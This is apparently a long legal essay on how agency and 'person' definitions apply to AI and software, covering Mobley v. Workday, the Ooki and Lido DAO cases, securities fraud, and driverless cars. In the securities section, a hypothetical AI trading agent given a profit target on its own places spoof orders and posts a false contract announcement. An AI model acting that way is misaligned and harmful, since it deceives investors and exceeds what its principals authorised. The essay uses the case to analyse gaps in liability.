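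Workday's use of software made no difference. Lin relied on *Spirt* (1982), in which an outside administrator calculated retirement benefits from mortality tables that favoured men. The Second Circuit held the administrator liable as the employer's agent because of the function it performed, without considering how it did the calculations. Lin refused to draw an "artificial distinction between software decisionmakers and human decisionmakers" because doing so would let an employer avoid discrimination law by buying a program instead of hiring a recruiting firm.

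The alleged agent in *Mobley* is Workday, a corporation, and not its software. Lin's wording can obscure this because she wrote of delegating functions to "an automated agent" and to Workday's tools. But only Workday is a defendant, and Title VII's definition of "person" includes corporations. On Mobley's theory, Workday uses the software to do its work, as the administrator in *Spirt* used mortality tables. The ruling therefore does not treat an AI system as a legal agent and is compatible with the Ninth Circuit's view that Perplexity's Assistant is a tool and not a person.

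Lin also worried about a responsibility gap. At the hearing, she asked about a vendor that knowingly sells a tool that rejects everyone who attended a historically Black college, when the employers buying it don't know it does this. Workday's lawyer accepted that an employer would have to know what the tool did to be liable for intentional discrimination. It seemed to Lin that if the vendor were not covered either, nobody would be liable for intentional discrimination.

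That gap would be only partial, because the applicants could still sue the employers for disparate impact, though Title VII allows compensatory and punitive damages only for intentional discrimination. They might also have a claim against the vendor under Section 1981, an 1866 statute that bans racial discrimination in contracts and is not limited to employers. An older applicant whom a tool rejected because of age would have no such claim against the vendor, so the argument for reading "agent" to include vendors is stronger in age cases.

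Mobley's claims of intentional discrimination failed because his argument that Workday knew of its tools' disparate effects did not show that it intended them. The disparate impact claims went ahead. At this stage Lin had to assume that his allegations were true, so she did not decide whether Workday was in fact an agent or whether its software discriminates.

### A billion applications

On 16 May 2025 Lin allowed the age claim to proceed provisionally as a collective action, a group lawsuit that people must choose to join. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting Preliminary Collective Certification* (2025) covers people aged 40 or over who have applied through Workday since September 2020 and were "denied employment recommendations". Applicants qualify only if Workday's AI scored, sorted, ranked or screened their application without recommending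 them, and either the employer received that result or Workday rejected them automatically.

Lin quoted Workday's statement that "1.1 billion applications were rejected using Workday" in the period, and many accounts of the case repeat the number. The statement comes from a March 2025 brief in which Workday argued that the group would be unmanageably large. Workday derived the figure from Mobley's estimate of 266 million applications and 24 million job offers in 2023 alone. The same brief cites a Workday employee's sworn declaration that customers *received* more than 1.1 billion applications between 2020 and 2024. The sworn declaration is better evidence, so 1.1 billion is best understood as the number of applications received. If about nine per cent led to offers, as in Mobley's estimate for 2023, roughly a billion applications did not.

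Both numbers count applications instead of people, and they include applicants of all ages and employers that had not switched on Workday's AI features, so neither measures the group in the lawsuit. Lin called the figure a rough estimate made without applying the limits in her definition. More than 15,000 people have joined the lawsuit so far.

In July 2025 she extended the collective to applicants processed using features from HiredScore, a company Workday had bought in 2024. Workday had objected that HiredScore was a separate product built on different technology.

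### Where the case stands

In January 2026 Workday argued that the ADEA protects employees, but not job applicants, from disparate impact. HR Dive reports that the federal appeals courts for the Seventh and Eleventh Circuits have held the same. Lin disagreed in an order of 6 March and let the age claim continue, but she found that the claims under California's Fair Employment and Housing Act lacked a sufficient connection to the state. Bussing summarises the order's effect as "not much, carry on" in *What the Court Actually did in Mobley v. Workday*, a lawyer's guide to the order.

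The plaintiffs amended their complaint, and on 22 June Lin let the California claims proceed because Workday allegedly designs and runs its tools from its headquarters there. Maatman, Brown and Underwood report in *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday's Motion* that she relied on *Raines v. U.S. Healthworks* (2023), a case about a company that medically screened job applicants. The California Supreme Court held in *Raines* that an employer's business agent can be directly liable for its own part in regulated activities. Workday's liability under the California statute therefore does not depend on proving its customers liable too.

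Lin then refused to let Workday take the age question to the Ninth Circuit immediately, according to Law360's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc*. In September the plaintiffs also sought to bring class claims, according to Columbus' BIN 1230's *Black Job Seekers Allege Workday's AI Hiring Tools Discriminate, Seek Class Action* (2026).

Workday responded on 10 November by opposing the class claims and asking Lin to break up the age collective. According to Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026), Workday argues that no evidence shows its AI ever scored most of the people who joined. It also says that applicants reported the same outcomes from the 112 employers that had enabled a challenged feature as from nearly 500 that had not. If the evidence supports this, the plaintiffs could find it harder to prove causation even if Workday is an agent. Lin will hear both motions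 on 9 March 2027.

### What makes someone an agent

Because the statutes do not define "agent", a court needs an interpretive default. In *Nationwide Mutual Insurance v. Darden* (1992), the U.S. Supreme Court presumed that when Congress uses a term with a settled common-law meaning, it adopts that meaning. The standard summary of that meaning is section 1.01 of the *Restatement (Third) of Agency*, which has four elements:

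- The principal shows that it wants another person to act for it.
- The agent acts on the principal's behalf.
- The agent acts subject to the principal's control.
- The agent agrees to this, or consents by doing the work.

An agent need not be an employee, and can be, for example, an estate agent or a lawyer. But the principal and the agent must both be persons, with the capacity to hold rights and owe duties. Workday, unlike its software, has that capacity. The drafters added that a program does not acquire this capacity by malfunctioning.

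Lin's order does not cite the *Restatement*. Her test was whether employers had delegated a traditional function, and she said little about control. Kirin Chang's 2026 *Stanford Law Review* essay, *Algorithm as Agent*, argues that the ruling nevertheless fits section 1.01 of the *Restatement*. Chang considers the first two elements uncontested, but Workday's March 2025 brief suggests otherwise. It describes the recruiting software as a product that customers operate themselves and "not a service that Workday offers or performs on customers' behalf". The element of control is even harder to establish.

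### Controlling a model you cannot inspect

Suppose a hospital advertises ten nursing jobs and receives 2,000 applications. A vendor's AI model, running on the vendor's servers, rejects 1,900 of them, and the hospital's recruiters read the rest. The model marks applicants down for gaps in employment, which disadvantages people who have been seriously ill. The hospital does not know this because the vendor keeps the model's workings secret. It is not obvious that the vendor is acting under the hospital's control.

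Chang replies that section 1.01 requires a *right* of control, which the principal need not exercise. The *Restatement*'s comments also allow for agents whose professional judgement the principal has no right to direct. For example, a lawyer is a client's agent even though the client cannot dictate the lawyer's opinion. The hospital can switch the feature off, reconfigure it, audit the results, overrule individual rejections or end the contract. In Chang's view, that is enough control, and the hospital has delegated only the moment-to-moment screening. Chang calls this "Functional Control Inversion".

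This deals well with the model's secrecy, since an employer cannot see inside a human recruiter's head either, and the recruiter is still an agent. But some of the powers Chang lists belong to any customer. A newspaper reader can cancel a subscription or ignore the editorials without making the newspaper an agent. Under the *Restatement*, a principal also has the right to give instructions after the relationship begins. The vendor would look like an agent if its contract required it to comply when the hospital told it to stop marking applicants down for employment gaps, and more like a supplier if the hospital could only accept the model as it is or turn it off.

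Workday's contracts and settings therefore matter more than the secrecy of its algorithms. Lin justified holding Workday separately liable partly because its tools were not alleged to be under its customers' "tight control", but weaker control makes section 1.01 harder to satisfy. Chang can answer that tight control distinguishes employees from other agents, and cites an appeals court that required only a "minimal level of control" for agency. Workday argues that its customers make the decisions because they can enable, disable or ignore its features and set their own conditions for automatic rejection, but this is also evidence that they control what Workday does for them.

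### Workday's defences

Workday relies mainly on *Miller v. Maxwell's International* (1993), in which the Ninth Circuit held that supervisors are not personally liable under Title VII or the ADEA. Workday reads *Miller* to mean that the words "any agent" make employers liable for what their agents do, but do not make the agents themselves liable. The *Miller* court reasoned that Congress had exempted small employers, so Congress could not have meant to expose individual employees to liability. The court also expected employers to discipline supervisors who discriminate. Lin held that Workday had raised its argument too late. She also rejected it on the merits, because she thought neither of *Miller*'s reasons applied to a large company outside the employer's organisation.

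Chang calls Workday's argument a "regional outlier", since the Supreme Court and several appeals courts have supported liability for outside agents. The argument is a little stronger than that suggests, because appeals courts across the country refuse to hold supervisors personally liable, even though supervisors are agents in the ordinary sense. Those courts already read "any agent" less literally than Lin did, and a higher court would have to explain why the words cover outside companies but not supervisors. Lin's answer is sensible, but it relies more on the statutes' purpose than on their wording.

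*Loper Bright v. Raimondo* (2024), in which the Supreme Court ended courts' deference to federal agencies' interpretations of ambiguous statutes, helps Workday less. In January 2025 the EEOC withdrew its guidance on AI in hiring, and in April 2025 the president ordered agencies to give disparate impact cases low priority. Chang argues that Mobley's case still has support because Lin based her reading of "agent" on the statutes and earlier cases, not on deference to the EEOC. Chang adds that *Loper Bright* requires courts to return to the statutory text, and therefore to the common-law meaning of "agent".

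This seems right. Workday has not used *Loper Bright* directly against the agent theory. It used the case against the separate ruling that the ADEA protects applicants from disparate impact, because an earlier decision Lin relied on had discussed the EEOC's view. Lin replied that the earlier decision had not depended on deference. If the Ninth Circuit eventually rejects the ADEA ruling, the age collective could fail, but Mobley's race and disability claims do not depend on it.

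Workday's broadest defence is that it merely sells a tool. It compares its recruiting software to Microsoft Word and says customers can review every application and make the decisions themselves. It explains rejections in the middle of the night by saying that an employer can set the software to reject, for example, anyone who will not relocate, which involves no AI and no choice by Workday.

Lin accepts that some vendors only supply tools. If an employer sorts applicants by birthdate in a spreadsheet and discards those over forty, the spreadsheet's maker is not the employer's agent, because the spreadsheet takes no part in deciding whom to hire. She distinguishes Workday's software because it allegedly recommends some candidates and rejects others on criteria the employer did not set. On that test, an automatic rejection at 1:50 a.m. does not make the vendor an agent if the software only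 applied the employer's own relocation rule.

Recommendations that a human later reviews are the hardest cases. Workday's Candidate Skills Match tool compares an application with the job posting and rates the match as "strong", "good", "fair" or "low". Chang would treat the vendor as an agent if recruiters almost always follow the ratings, but not if they treat them as one factor among several. This test is realistic because a recruiter with 2,000 applications may never open one rated "low". But it makes the vendor's legal status depend on how its customers' recruiters use the ratings, which the vendor may not know. It also supports Workday's argument in November that a court could judge agency only job by job, which would make a single lawsuit on behalf of thousands of applicants difficult. Lin avoids much of this problem by asking whether the software takes part in the decision, however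 much weight a recruiter gives it.

Applicants may not always need to show that a vendor is the employer's agent. In January 2026 the plaintiffs in *Kistler v. Eightfold AI* sued another vendor of hiring software under the Fair Credit Reporting Act and a similar California statute, which regulate companies that compile reports on people.

### Software and agency law by analogy

*Mobley* leaves open whether agency law has any use when the only "agent" is a program. Deborah DeMott, a law professor and the principal drafter of the *Restatement (Third) of Agency*, argued in 2026 that AI agents are instruments of the people who use them and not agents at common law, which is also the *Restatement*'s position. An AI agent that produces a sentence agreeing to an instruction takes on no legal duty, because a court could not enforce one against it.

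A court could still apply some agency rules by analogy. Apparent authority, for example, could bind the teacher to her AI agent's order for 100 chairs. If a hospital lets an AI agent send job offers from its official address, the same rule could bind the hospital to an offer of a full-time post, even if it had secretly limited the agent to part-time ones. Treating the program purely as an instrument would probably give the same result. That approach is less helpful if the applicant knew of the limit, because the user of an instrument is ordinarily responsible for what it does, whereas agency law has a developed set of rules about what an outsider knew of an agent's authority.

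The analogy works for attribution because only the hospital and the applicant need to be legal persons, but it fails for rules that make the agent itself liable. Reading "any agent" in Title VII to include Workday's software would harm the applicants it was supposed to help. It would add a defendant with no assets and let Workday argue that the program was the agent and that Workday had only supplied it.

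California's October 2025 regulations avoid the ambiguity by defining an agent as a "person" who performs a traditional function of the employer, including "in whole or in part through the use of an automated decision system". Under this definition, the agent is the person who uses the system rather than the system itself, as in the best reading of *Mobley*.

### When there is no vendor

Now suppose the hospital downloads a free AI model that anyone can copy, and its own staff set the model up to score nurses. Chang argues that the model's publisher is not an agent, because the hospital has delegated nothing to it and the publisher, which may not know the hospital exists, has not agreed to act for the hospital.

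The hospital is still liable, because it is the employer and the scoring is its own hiring practice. If the model disadvantages disabled applicants, the hospital must show that its criteria are job-related and necessary for the business. It cannot defend itself by saying nobody there understood the model, because a disparate impact claim does not require knowledge. If a staff engineer had deliberately trained the model to reject graduates of historically Black colleges, the hospital could also face a claim of intentional discrimination, based on the engineer's intent.

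But when employers use a free model, applicants have no common defendant like Workday. If 300 hospitals run the same model, it may reject the same nurse 300 times, and she would have to sue each hospital separately. A single hospital may have too few applicants for her to prove a statistical disparity, and she may never learn that they all used the same model.

The federal statutes do not cover very small employers. A clinic with twelve employees is not an "employer" under Title VII or the ADA, and a vendor that screens only for such clinics is not covered either, because "any agent" means the agent of an employer large enough to be covered. State law may fill this gap. California's statute, for example, generally applies to employers with five or more employees.

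It is harder to classify a vendor that builds a screening model for the hospital, hands it over and has no further role. Lin thought it would be absurd if the administrator in *Spirt* could have escaped liability by selling the employer an automated system that paid women less. On her reasoning, it should not matter whose servers run the model, although that mattered in Perplexity's case. But under section 1.01 of the *Restatement*, an agent acts for the principal and subject to its control, and this vendor no longer does either. A court that applied that definition literally would probably treat the vendor as a seller and leave the hospital as the only defendant.

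## Securities and derivatives law: the Ooki DAO case and AI traders

An employer can be liable for biased hiring software without intending the bias, but most of the law against fraud in financial markets applies only to a "person" who acted with scienter, a guilty state of mind. An AI agent that trades shares or futures is not a person, and the people who run it may not know what it is doing.

### "Any person who"

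The Securities Act of 1933 mainly governs how securities first reach the public, and the Securities Exchange Act of 1934 governs later trading. The Commodity Exchange Act (CEA) governs futures and other derivatives, which are contracts whose value depends on the price of something else. Each has its own definition of "person":

| Statute | "Person" |
|---|---|
| Securities Act | Means an individual, corporation, partnership, association, joint-stock company, trust, unincorporated organisation or government |
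| Exchange Act | Means a natural person, company or government; "company" covers any organised group of persons |
| CEA | Includes individuals, associations, partnerships, corporations and trusts |

The two securities statutes define "person" using the word "means", so their lists are closed. The Commodity Exchange Act's list is open-ended, like the Dictionary Act's, but a program does not fit easily into it or into either of the securities lists.

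The definitions of regulated businesses also depend on the word "person." Under the Exchange Act, a broker is "any person engaged in the business of effecting transactions in securities" for others. The Investment Advisers Act of 1940 defines an investment adviser as "any person who, for compensation," engages in the business of advising others about securities. A program that regularly buys shares for customers is not a person and so is not a broker, but the company that offers it may well be, because a company can carry on a business through software.

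### A trading platform run by votes

The Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which enforces the CEA, tested the meaning of "person" in *CFTC v. Ooki DAO*. From June 2019, the company bZeroX ran software on the Ethereum blockchain that let users put up collateral and bet on the relative prices of digital currencies. bZeroX held "Administrator Keys", which allowed it to change the code, pause trading and direct money to users.

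In August 2021 its founders, Tom Bean and Kyle Kistner, transferred the keys to a decentralised autonomous organisation (DAO), later renamed Ooki DAO. A DAO lets people run something jointly through blockchain software, without central management. The DAO's token holders voted on how to use the keys, and the platform kept trading and collecting fees. The CFTC alleged that the founders made the transfer to put the platform beyond regulators' reach. In September 2022 it sued the DAO and settled with bZeroX and the founders, who paid $250,000, according to Blockworks.

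The DAO had no address or officers to receive the CFTC's lawsuit. In its *Order Granting Plaintiff's Motion for Alternative Service*, the US District Court for the Northern District of California allowed the agency to send the papers through the help chat box on the DAO's website and to post a notice in the DAO's online forum, where somebody soon started discussing the lawsuit.

Four outside groups then objected, including the investment firms Paradigm and Andreessen Horowitz. They argued that Ooki DAO was a technology, so suing it was like suing the internet. Judge William Orrick of the US District Court for the Northern District of California rejected this argument in his *Order Concluding That Service Has Been Achieved* (2022). He reasoned that the CFTC could have sued bZeroX for how it used the keys, and that it could likewise sue the group that now held them.

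The group could be sued in its own name only if it was an unincorporated association, which California law defines as two or more persons joined by mutual consent for a common lawful purpose. Orrick found that the token holders shared the purpose of governing the DAO, even if they had voted against a decision or had not voted at all. The objectors cited cases holding that street gangs were not associations because they had no lawful purpose. Orrick answered that running a trading platform is lawful if the operator follows the rules. California courts also ask whether fairness requires them to recognise the group as a legal entity. Orrick thought fairness did require it, because the platform was allegedly breaking federal law and "someone must be responsible".

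The CFTC had counted token holders as members if they voted, because a person who votes tokens has "voluntarily participated in the group" (quoted in Ifrah Law's *CFTC Wins Suit Against DAO with Potential Broad Implications for DAO Ecosystem*). Orrick suggested that merely holding a token was enough, since the only apparent reason to hold one was the right to vote.

### What the default judgment decided

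The Commodity Futures Trading Commission won by default in June 2023 because nobody appeared for Ooki DAO. Judge Orrick of the US District Court for the Northern District of California held in his *Order Granting Motion for Default Judgment* (2023) that the DAO was an association and therefore a "person" under the Commodity Exchange Act. He found that it had run an illegal trading platform, acted as an unregistered futures commission merchant (a firm that takes customers' orders for derivatives) and failed to check its customers' identities. He imposed the statutory penalty of $214,514 for each of the three violations, $643,542 in all, banned further violations and ordered the website taken down.

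The decision is weaker precedent than the CFTC (2023) suggested the next day, when it called the ruling "precedent-setting". When a defendant defaults, the court assumes the plaintiff's factual allegations are true, and Orrick declined to adopt the findings of fact that the CFTC had drafted for him. A district court's ruling also does not bind other courts. In December the objectors had warned that the case was heading for a default in which no defendant would contest the merits. Orrick had replied that the DAO could appear and argue them, and that he was not yet deciding whether it could be liable under the CEA. Six months later he decided that it could, largely by referring back to his December analysis.

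Still, the ruling deserves more weight than most default judgments, because four well-funded objectors had argued the legal question in detail. They hardly disputed how the platform worked. Their one factual objection was that token holders did not really control it, which was hard to argue given the keys.

Ooki DAO was the only defendant, so the judgment did not order any token holder to pay. A later case raised the question of whether the people behind a DAO owe its debts.

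### Who stands behind Lido

Lido DAO pools its users' cryptocurrency and stakes it, which means putting it up as collateral to help verify transactions on Ethereum in return for rewards. In 2023 Andrew Samuels bought about 132 Lido tokens on a public exchange, sold them at a loss and sued under section 12(a)(1) of the Securities Act. That provision lets buyers recover their money from "any person" who sold them a security that should have been registered and was not. Buyers do not have to prove scienter, a wrongful state of mind such as intent to deceive.

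In *Samuels v. Lido DAO* (2024), a company called Dolphin CL appeared in the US District Court for the Northern District of California to argue that Lido was just autonomous software. Judge Vince Chhabria disagreed. The complaint alleged that Lido held votes, kept a treasury and had hired more than 70 people, and he called these "the actions of an entity run by people".

He then found that Samuels had adequately alleged a general partnership. In California, two or more persons who carry on a business for profit as co-owners form a partnership whether or not they intend to, and each partner is normally liable for all the partnership's debts. Samuels had also sued four investors. Chhabria kept Paradigm, Andreessen Horowitz and Dragonfly in the case because they had allegedly helped run Lido or were in a position to. He dismissed the fourth, Robot Ventures, which had allegedly done little more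 than buy tokens and praise the project.

Paradigm and Andreessen Horowitz objected that section 11 of the Securities Act mentions partners while section 12 does not. Chhabria answered that federal law makes the partnership liable, because "person" includes a partnership, and state law then makes the partners pay. The partners could have avoided paying by choosing a form of business that limits their liability.

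The ruling came on a motion to dismiss, so Chhabria also had to assume the allegations were true. He left open whether the partners were only the founders or everyone who had ever voted or held a token. If buying tokens can make someone a partner, a buyer might take on "potentially limitless exposure" for old debts, according to *Decentralized Autonomous Organization (DAO) Treated as General Partnership for Liability Purposes*, on Eric Goldman's blog.

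Both judges found a defendant by looking for the people who controlled the software. Their approach would also work if AI agents held the tokens, as long as the agents voted on behalf of users. If one woman runs forty agents that hold all of a DAO's tokens, there is no association or partnership, because both need at least two persons. But she is a person, so a regulator could sue her. An agent with no owner would be a harder problem, which some proposals on AI personhood try to solve.

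### An agent told to make a profit

Suppose a small investment firm gives an AI agent control of its trading account and its social media account, and tells it to make as much profit as possible by Friday. The agent buys 100,000 shares in a shipping company at $2 each. It then places large buy orders and cancels them before anyone can accept, which makes demand look stronger than it is. It also falsely posts, in the firm's name, that the company has won a navy contract. The price rises to $3, the agent sells, and the firm makes $100,000. Nobody at the firm suggested either trick or knew about it.

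The main prohibition is section 10(b) of the Exchange Act, together with Rule 10b-5 of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). In *Ernst & Ernst v. Hochfelder* (1976), the U.S. Supreme Court held that a violation requires scienter, which it described as an intent "to deceive, manipulate, or defraud". Appeals courts also accept recklessness, but only when the danger of misleading investors is so obvious that the defendant must have been aware of it.

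The trades and the post are easy to attribute to the firm because the agent used the firm's accounts, but the firm's state of mind is harder to establish. In *United States v. Coscia* (2017), an appeals court upheld futures trader Michael Coscia's conviction for placing orders that he intended to cancel. Coscia had also used software, but its programmer testified that Coscia had asked for a program that worked as a decoy. Nobody asked for a decoy in the firm's case. A court that applied Singapore's programmer's-knowledge rule would also find no guilty state of mind to attribute to the firm.

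The plaintiffs' best argument is that the instruction was reckless. The firm set a profit target and a deadline, forbade nothing and let the agent make public statements. The argument might succeed if the firm had seen the agent try something similar the week before. Without such a warning it probably fails, because this kind of recklessness is closer to knowledge than to carelessness, and the firm may honestly have relied on the provider's safeguards.

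Investors who sue face a further obstacle under a 1995 statute. They must plead facts that give rise to a "strong inference" of scienter, and they usually cannot demand the firm's documents until the complaint survives a motion to dismiss. Those documents include the agent's logs, which might show whether anyone was watching it.

### Who made the false statement

Rule 10b-5(b) makes it unlawful for any person to "make" an untrue statement of a material fact. In *Janus Capital Group v. First Derivative Traders* (2011), investors sued a management company for allegedly helping to write misleading documents for a group of mutual funds. The Supreme Court held 5–4 that the maker of a statement is "the person or entity with ultimate authority" over its content and over whether and how to communicate it. Justice Thomas compared the management company to a speechwriter. The funds were legally separate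 from the company and had issued the documents, so only the funds had made the statements.

The agent in the example is not a person, and a court is unlikely to call it an "entity" either, even though it had authority in the everyday sense that it chose the words and decided to publish them. The firm is the natural maker. It owned the account and could have required approval for every post, and under *Janus* the name on a statement is strong evidence of who made it. The firm could object that it had no authority over words it never saw, but accepting that argument would leave the statement with no maker, which is a good reason to reject it. The firm's argument would be stronger if the agent had opened an anonymous account that the firm did not know existed.

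*Janus* does protect the company that supplied the agent, because that company had no say in whether the post appeared, even if its model produced every word.

In *Lorenzo v. SEC* (2019), the Supreme Court held that someone who is not the maker of a false statement can still be liable for knowingly spreading it. Francis Lorenzo, who worked at a brokerage firm, e-mailed investors that a company had $10 million in "confirmed assets", although he knew the assets were nearly worthless. His boss had supplied the text, so under *Janus* the boss was the maker. The Court held Lorenzo liable under the parts of Rule 10b-5 that prohibit fraudulent schemes and practices.

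If one of the firm's partners sees the post on Wednesday, realises that it is false and forwards it to clients, *Lorenzo* applies. It might also apply to a partner who notices the cancelled orders and leaves the agent running to benefit from them, though that is less certain, because the defendant in *Lorenzo* sent the e-mails himself. In both cases a human knows of the deception. *Lorenzo* widens the range of conduct that counts as fraud but does not change the scienter requirement.

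### Control of a "person"

Section 20(a) of the Exchange Act looks more promising, because it makes anyone who "controls any person liable" under the Act liable to the same extent as that person, unless they acted in good faith and did not induce the violation. The firm had more control over its agent than most employers have over their traders, since it could read every instruction the agent received and switch the agent off.

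But section 20(a) applies only if there is a primary violator who is a "person liable" under the Act. If a human trader had cancelled the orders and written the post, the trader would be that violator, and the firm would have to show good faith to escape liability as a controlling person. If software did both instead, no participant would have guilty intent, so there would be no primary violator and the firm would not be liable as a controlling person.

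Several neighbouring provisions have the same flaw:

- Section 20(b) prohibits a person from violating the Act "through or by means of any other person".
- The SEC can punish a broker for failing to supervise "another person who commits such a violation".
- The CEA's own control provision applies to those who control "any person who has violated" that Act.
- The CEA also treats the act of an "official, agent, or other person" as the act of the organisation they work for, with no defence of good faith. This is broader than section 20(a), but it still requires a person.

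Section 20(a) is still useful if the firm itself is liable, perhaps because it was reckless. The firm is then a primary violator, and investors can pursue whoever controls it. This matters when the firm has no money but its owner does.

### Does direct liability fill the hole?

The SEC has a better option in section 17(a) of the Securities Act, which covers fraud in the offer or sale of securities. In *Aaron v. SEC* (1980), the Supreme Court held that two of its three parts do not require scienter, so negligence is enough. One prohibits obtaining money "by means of any untrue statement of a material fact", and the other prohibits practices that operate as a fraud on the buyer. The firm sold its shares at a price that the false post had raised, and giving an unsupervised agent a profit target and a public account looks careless. The SEC could seek a penalty and the $100,000.

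This closes much of the gap for the SEC but little of it for investors, because most courts do not let investors sue under section 17(a). People who bought at $3 would depend on the SEC to recover the money and distribute it. The CEA also has no general equivalent, so if the agent had traded wheat futures, the CFTC would normally have to prove intent or recklessness.

Regulated firms also have duties that depend more on their systems than on anyone's intentions. On 1 August 2012, faulty software at the broker Knight Capital sent more than four million orders into the market in under an hour while trying to fill 212 customer orders. Knight lost over $460 million, and in 2013 it paid $12 million to settle SEC charges that it lacked adequate controls. The SEC did not need to show that anyone had intended the orders. CFTC rules require registered firms to supervise how their staff handle customers'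 accounts, and a firm can break that duty even if nobody it supervises has broken another rule. A customer who runs an agent on a home computer has no such duties, although the customer's broker does.

Suppose the firm tests the agent thoroughly, forbids market manipulation in its instructions and reviews the trades every evening, but the agent still manipulates the market and deceives buyers in one afternoon. The firm is not reckless or even negligent, and no person has violated section 10(b), 17(a) or 20(a). Unless the buyers can recover their losses under state law, the firm keeps the profit. This is a real responsibility gap, though probably a rare one. Congress could close it by making whoever controls a trading program liable for conduct that would be fraud if a human did it knowingly. Even if Congress kept a defence of good faith, it could still require the firm to return the profit.

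### What the regulators have said

Almost everything that US financial regulators have said about AI agents since 2025 has been in guidance or speeches. Guidance explains how an agency or its staff understand the existing rules. A speech is not binding, though it may indicate what is coming. A rule that an agency adopts after public notice and comment is binding. The SEC proposed a rule in 2023 on conflicts of interest when brokers and advisers use predictive software, but withdrew it in June 2025.

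The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private body that oversees brokers under the SEC's supervision, has said the most about AI agents. Its annual oversight report, published in December 2025, had a new section on them. In its release, FINRA warned that agents may act without human approval or beyond the user's "actual or intended scope and authority". According to Debevoise's *FINRA’s 2026 Regulatory Oversight Report* (2025), FINRA's report also discusses logging prompts and outputs, recording which model version was used and having humans check the results. DLA Piper's *FINRA flags generative AI risks and governance expectations* (2025) adds that firms should adapt their written supervisory procedures where necessary.

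FINRA executive Greg Ruppert's article *Emerging Trend in GenAI* later described what brokers were trying out, including agents that devise and carry out trading strategies. It noted that AI agents are "clearly not" people and warned that a poorly designed reward function, the measure of success used to train an agent, could lead the agent to make decisions that harm investors or markets. A disclaimer says that the article creates no new requirements and that FINRA's existing rules are technology neutral. Such warnings can still matter in court, because a broker that has read this one will find it harder to claim that it could not have foreseen the harm a profit target might cause.

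Finder's *Is agentic trading safe?* (2026) reports that Robinhood's launch of AI trading tools led members of Congress to question the SEC. According to Law360's *Dem Lawmakers Probe SEC On Brokerage AI Agents*, Democrats on the House Financial Services Committee asked about brokers' responsibilities and "the accountability of AI developers". In October 2026, the SEC's director of investment management told advisers not to wait for guidance on AI, according to The Professions Cloud's *The SEC Says Don't Wait for AI Guidance* (2026). For now, advisers have to apply the existing rules.

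The CFTC's chairman, Michael Selig, has asked more questions than he has answered. His March speech, *The Next Era Of American Markets Leadership* (Selig, 2026), covered both AI-driven trading and the registration of developers of decentralised finance software, according to Yellow's *CFTC Chief Lays Out Sweeping Crypto Agenda*. He opened with the customary disclaimer that the views were his own. The disclaimer meant less than usual because he was then the only member of a commission designed for five, but the speech still did not create a rule.

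In September the CFTC (2026) announced a series of public forums on new financial technology. EconoTimes' *CFTC Panel to Discuss Oversight of Autonomous-Agent Trading* (2026) reports that the first forum included a panel on whether and how the CFTC's rules apply when agents trade for market participants, and that the agenda listed topics for discussion only. Law360's *CFTC's Selig Vows 'Grounded' Oversight Of Agentic Finance* reports that the CFTC's Selig promised a "grounded" approach at the forum and asked the industry for its views.

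### Must the operator register?

None of the three regulators appears to have adopted a registration rule specifically for people who operate AI agents, so whether they must register depends on the existing definitions. A person who uses an agent to trade only their own money is not a broker or an adviser, because both work for others. The investment firm in the example must register as an adviser or qualify for an exemption if it manages clients' money for a fee, whether a human or an agent picks the shares.

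The legal position of the agent's provider is uncertain. In *SEC v. Coinbase* (2024), a federal judge in New York held that the SEC had not adequately alleged that Coinbase acted as a broker by offering wallet software, partly because users kept control of their assets and trades. A provider whose agent chooses and places the trades does considerably more. If it charges for this, it also starts to resemble an investment adviser. The Supreme Court exempted publishers of impersonal advice in *Lowe v. SEC* (1985), but an agent that studies one customer's savings and trades accordingly hardly fits that exemption. Automation did not protect Ooki DAO, which Orrick treated as an unregistered futures commission merchant although software handled every trade.

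At the October forum, Selig imagined a refrigerator that stakes Ether, Ethereum's currency, and spends the rewards on groceries. EconoTimes' *CFTC Chair Selig Raises Accountability Questions for Crypto-Trading Agents* (2026) reports that he used it to ask whether developers must register, who is responsible for what an agent does and how a regulator could identify the customer behind its trades. If the refrigerator also traded futures, the owner would not have to register to trade her own money. A manufacturer that charged for the service could have to register as a commodity trading advisor, which the CEA defines as a "person" who advises others on such trades for profit. The CFTC exempts from registration some advisors who give everyone the same advice, but not those who direct their clients' accounts.

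## Who is the driver of a driverless car

US financial regulators have not yet decided whether the companies behind AI trading agents must register. Driverless cars, by contrast, already carry number plates, and California requires the company that deploys them to have a permit, so the state knows who deployed each car. But until July 2026, a driverless car there could make an illegal turn in front of a police officer without anyone getting a ticket, because the rules of the road apply to a "driver". California and several other places have dealt with this by naming a company that must answer for the car.

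### "Whatever (as opposed to whoever)"

In November 2015 Google's self-driving car project (now Waymo) asked the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road-safety agency, who or what the driver would be in a car without a steering wheel or pedals. Many federal standards for how cars are built mention the driver. For example, the driver must be able to reach certain controls and see certain warning lights. The regulations define the driver as the occupant sitting "immediately behind the steering control system", and nobody in Google's car would fit that description.

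Google suggested that NHTSA could ignore the word "driver", apply it to the driving system, or apply parts of it to whoever sat in the left front seat. NHTSA (2016) chose the driving system. No occupant could drive the car, so the agency thought it made more sense to look for "whatever (as opposed to whoever) is doing the driving".

NHTSA could treat software as the driver because the word "driver" in these standards mostly determines where equipment goes and how it must work, and doesn't impose a duty on anyone. The manufacturer has to certify that its cars comply and recall them if they are defective, so calling the software the driver relieved nobody of responsibility. In hacking law, by contrast, "whoever" identifies the person a court can punish.

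The letter did not solve all of Google's equipment problems. The brake standard requires a foot control, and NHTSA noted that the driving system had no feet or hands. The agency accepted that a warning light could be "visible" to software, but it had no way to test whether a car met that requirement. Google would have needed exemptions or new rules. NHTSA also limited its interpretation to Google's design and said it might change or revoke that interpretation.

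The letter did not change the rules of the road, as IndustryWeek noted at the time. States write those rules, and state law mostly determines who pays for a crash. If a state court had applied NHTSA's interpretation to a traffic offence, it would have had to treat the self-driving equipment as the offender and fine it.

### An illegal turn in San Bruno

Early on 27 September 2025, police in San Bruno, south of San Francisco, were looking for drunk drivers when a Waymo taxi made an illegal U-turn in front of them. The taxi pulled over and connected the officers to a Waymo employee, according to the television station KTNV. The officers reported the "glitch" but wrote no ticket. The department explained that its "citation books don't have a box for 'robot'" (Carrier Management, 2025).

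California's Vehicle Code defines a driver as "a person who drives or is in actual physical control of a vehicle". For a moving violation, the officer normally writes the driver's name and address on a notice to appear in court, and the driver signs a promise to appear. The Waymo employee was not driving, and the car could not sign the promise.

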